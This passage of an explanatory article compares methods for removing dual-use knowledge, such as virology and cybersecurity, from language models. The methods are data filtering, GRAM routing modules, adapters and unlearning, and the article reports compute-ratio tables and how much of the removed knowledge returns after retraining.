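Inverting the curve gives the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a loss ℓ, which is L⁻¹(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/b) − s₀. The *compute ratio* of another model is

L⁻¹(that model's final loss) / L⁻¹(the baseline's final loss).

A ratio of 1 matches the baseline, and a ratio of 0.6 means that the model predicts the topic as well as the baseline did after 60% of its training. A small difference in loss can change the ratio a lot. With b = 0.1 and s₀ = 0, for example, a loss 5% above the baseline's gives a ratio of 1.05^(−10) ≈ 0.61, which doesn't mean that the model has lost 39% of its knowledge in any ordinary sense.

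### Five versions of a story model

The first test used about two million computer-generated children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics had their own modules, and the other 44 served as general text. Roland and colleagues trained one GRAM model with 26 million parameters and five filtered models, one without any of the four topics and four that each kept one of them. The table gives the filtered model's compute ratio followed by GRAM's, from their project page. Bold marks the topic each version keeps.

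| Version | General stories | Deadlines | Aliens | Bygone eras | Cultural traditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General only | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.84 / 0.85 |
| With deadlines | 0.95 / 0.94 | **0.95 / 0.97** | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| With aliens | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.65 / 0.61 | **0.99 / 0.99** | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.86 / 0.85 |
| With bygone eras | 0.98 / 0.94 | 0.66 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.69 | **0.96 / 0.93** | 0.89 / 0.87 |
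| With cultural traditions | 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.66 / 0.62 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 0.91 | **0.95 / 0.93** |

The two values in each of the 25 pairs differ by at most 0.04. The columns for deadlines and aliens are more informative than the one for bygone eras. A model that has never trained on stories about bygone eras still reaches 0.90, presumably because other stories teach most of what it needs, so the deletion has little effect to reproduce.

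How closely GRAM matches the filtered models depends on the setting p_as. With p_as at 0, GRAM averaged 0.69 on the removed topics, 0.88 on the kept ones and 0.90 on general stories. Setting p_as to 1 let the core learn from every topic and raised these scores to 0.89, 1.04 and 0.97, so the model also improved on the topics it was supposed to lack. With p_as at 0.3, GRAM averaged 0.77 on the removed topics, close to the filtered models' 0.78.

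The other probability, how often the core trains with random modules, matters when a module stays on. When the core never trained alongside the modules, its ratio on general stories was 0.98 with all of them deleted but 0.87 with one active. When it trained with random modules half of the time, both ratios were about 0.93.

### Four specialist domains

The second test used models with 800 million parameters. They trained on 16 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for specialised or proprietary code. Each figure below is an average over five versions of the same kind as before, one with none of the four domains and four with one domain each. "Removed, retrained" is the ratio on removed domains after further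 training on a small sample from them.

| Method | General text | Kept domains | Removed domains | Removed, retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering (five models) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM (one model) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA adapters (one model) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt, removal after training | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM and the adapters removed the domains about as well as filtering did, with a fifth of the training compute. Both outperformed the filtered models on the domains they kept, so the match didn't extend to those domains. Roland and colleagues suggest that GRAM benefits from learning all four domains at once. When training GRAM, they also sampled specialist text at three or four times its share of the data, which they say was partly to approximate filtering.

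After retraining, GRAM recovered slightly more than the filtered models, by more than the variation between runs. The adapters recovered slightly less. One would expect this if some specialist knowledge entered GRAM's core, which learned from half of the specialist batches, while the frozen model under the adapters had not been trained on any.

GRAM did better than the adapters when several modules were active at once. With all four active, its ratio was 0.90 on general text and 0.95 on virology, compared with 0.76 and 0.78 for the adapters. Roland and colleagues compared only five of the sixteen possible combinations of modules with models trained on the corresponding filtered data.

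### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The third test repeated the comparison at seven sizes, with more training data for larger models. In every case the model kept virology and lost the other three domains. These are the average ratios on the lost domains at five of the sizes:

| Parameters | Filtering | GRAM | LoRA | Filtering, retrained | GRAM, retrained | LoRA, retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
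| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

GRAM's gap to filtering shrank from 0.04 to almost nothing, although the two largest sizes had only one run each. On virology, which all the models kept, GRAM reached 1.51 at 5 billion parameters, compared with 1.01 for filtering. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to a change in how they combined batches at that size, after which GRAM still received extra specialist text that it no longer needed.

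The ratios fall with model size because larger models trail a baseline of their own size by more, even though in absolute terms they predict the removed domains better than small models do. The retraining sample was the same size for every model, so its share of a domain's original training text fell from about 22% for the smallest models to 0.2% for the largest. Some of the apparent gain in resistance to retraining comes from that smaller share.

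### Matching outputs without matching the model

MaxEnt, the last method in the table for the 800-million-parameter models, trains the finished baseline further to make its predictions on unwanted topics as uncertain as possible. Judged by predictions straight after removal, it seemed to remove more than filtering, with a ratio of 0.46 against 0.53. But a little retraining raised the ratio to 0.91 for MaxEnt and only 0.58 for the filtered models. Most of the knowledge had stayed in the MaxEnt model's weights, and the removal had mainly kept it from reaching the output.

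Imitating a model trained on filtered data more closely doesn't prevent the unwanted capability from returning. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tests an idealised removal method, in which a model that knows the unwanted material learns to copy the outputs of one that never saw it. The copy regains the unwanted capability after a few steps of further training. If the copying model starts from random weights instead, it learns the wanted behaviour without the unwanted capability. Two networks with similar outputs can therefore respond very differently to the same further training, depending on their starting weights.

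Unlike accuracy and loss, retraining thus indirectly compares the insides of two models, without requiring us to match their neurons.

Recovery alone doesn't prove that knowledge survived, because a filtered model also learns a topic when trained on it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) analyses why even an exact ablation doesn't last if training continues. How fast the concept returns depends on how strongly the final layer uses the directions that the ablation leaves intact, and on the covariance between the model's error and the concept. In a well-trained model this covariance is zero, since otherwise the model could reduce its loss by using the concept more. Ablation removes the concept's contribution to the prediction, so the error now varies with the concept, and training rebuilds the concept in the remaining directions. This couldn't happen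 in the profession classifiers, because their encoder stayed frozen.

The useful baseline for relearning speed is therefore how fast a filtered model learns. Shilov and colleagues compared ways of removing biology from models of 254 million parameters trained on the English Wikipedia. They retrained each model on biology until it predicted the subject as well as an ordinary model. A model that had lost biology after training needed 50 steps. Two filtered models needed 325 and 350 steps, and the model trained with selective gradient masking needed 350.

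The masked model was also slightly worse at general text, which could have slowed its recovery. To check this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with earlier versions of the filtered models that were equally weak at general text. The masked model's loss on biology fell faster at first than that of one filtered model, then followed the same course. They conclude that the method had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

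Moving knowledge into a removable part after ordinary training is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries this with a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain many subnetworks that specialise in different inputs. It trains new subnetworks on hazardous biology and then deletes them. Before a further cleanup step, the remaining model still scored 64.3% on a test of hazardous biology knowledge. The training rule stops new material from entering the original subnetworks but doesn't remove what they learned earlier, which can still affect the output after the deletion.

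### Missing labels and two targets

All the GRAM results so far assume that every text is labeled correctly, but real filters make mistakes. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before pretraining models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random baseline, so much of the capability remained. Shilov and colleagues cite another classifier that found 98% of the hazardous biology texts, but more than half of the texts it flagged were harmless.

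Roland and colleagues removed the labels from a random half of the data and trained models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and the adapters treated unlabelled text as general text. GRAM switched on the core and every module for unlabelled text and trained them all on it.

| Method | General text | Removed domains | Removed, retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
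| LoRA adapters | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Deleting GRAM's modules removed much more than filtering did, although retraining reduced the advantage from 0.25 to 0.09. Roland and colleagues attribute this advantage to what Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. The module first learns about its topic from labelled text. It then helps to predict unlabelled text on the same topic, which leaves less error for the core to learn from.

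Suppose a prediction on virology text needs a correction of 1, and the module has learned to supply 0.9 of it from labelled examples. The remaining error on unlabelled virology text is then only 0.1. If the core and the module learn equally fast, each learns half of this, so the core ends with 0.05. A filtered model has no module, so its core learns the whole correction from the virology texts the filter missed.

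Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted topic. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After ablation, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. They also examined the gradients and found that Spanish stories mostly changed the reserved weights even with the masks off.

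When labels are missing, "the filtered model" can mean either the model trained on the data as actually filtered, which still contain half of the specialist text, or the model trained on the data as ideally filtered, which contain none. The two are the same when every label is right. Here the actually filtered model has a ratio of 0.85 on removed domains. The scaling runs give an idea of the ratio for an ideally filtered model, since a correctly filtered model of the same size scored 0.50 there, though that average left out virology. GRAM's 0.60 is much closer to 0.50 than to 0.85. Developers presumably want the ideally filtered model, so GRAM's failure to match the actually filtered one is an improvement in this case.

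The missing labels were chosen at random, so the labelled half resembled the unlabelled half, which probably helped GRAM. A real classifier tends to miss unusual texts, and a module trained on typical ones may not absorb those. Roland and colleagues suggest studying such errors in future research. The Wikipedia experiment offers some evidence about them, because its labels came from a real classifier that assigns each article only one topic, even though articles on other topics also contain biology.

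### Entangled knowledge

Shilov and colleagues compared two filters on Wikipedia. The weak one removed only articles labelled as biology, and the strict one also removed those labelled as medicine, chemistry, or earth and environment. For each kind of text, the table shows how much of an ordinary model's training compute each method effectively lost. The conversion from loss to compute differs from the one used for GRAM, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

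| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The figures are negative because the filtered models used the freed training time to train on other articles. Masking removed the most biology knowledge. It did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter, but far more than the weak filter. Even the weak filter did some damage, although it left every article on those subjects in the data, because some of what a model learns about medicine comes from biology articles.

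General text can also teach a model about the unwanted topic. In the 800-million-parameter model with adapters, the version that kept only virology had a compute ratio of 0.10 on Lisp, 0.60 on nuclear physics and 0.72 on cybersecurity. GRAM's figures were similar, at 0.07, 0.65 and 0.76. The averages in the earlier tables don't show these differences. The frozen model had seen no text labelled as any of these three domains, so general text had evidently taught it little about Lisp but much of what it needed to predict papers on cybersecurity. Even a deletion that matched filtering perfectly would leave the knowledge learned from general text in the model.

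General biology and virology are a harder case of the same kind. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. A filter that removes only virology papers may leave enough of that knowledge in the textbooks, but removing the textbooks makes the model useless for biology. Routing involves the same choice, because deleting the virology module also deletes general biology if it was routed there, but leaves it available for making a weapon if it was routed to the core. General biology resembles the mixed feature in the linear classifier, which carried both gender and profession.

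Cloud and colleagues argue that routing could still isolate a narrower set of capabilities than a filter can, but they don't claim that it avoids the trade-off. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* warns that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method, including filtering, to separate cleanly. It adds that the GRAM experiments measured next-word prediction, not performance on real tasks. The experiments therefore don't show how much of the remaining ability to predict virology papers would help someone do virology.
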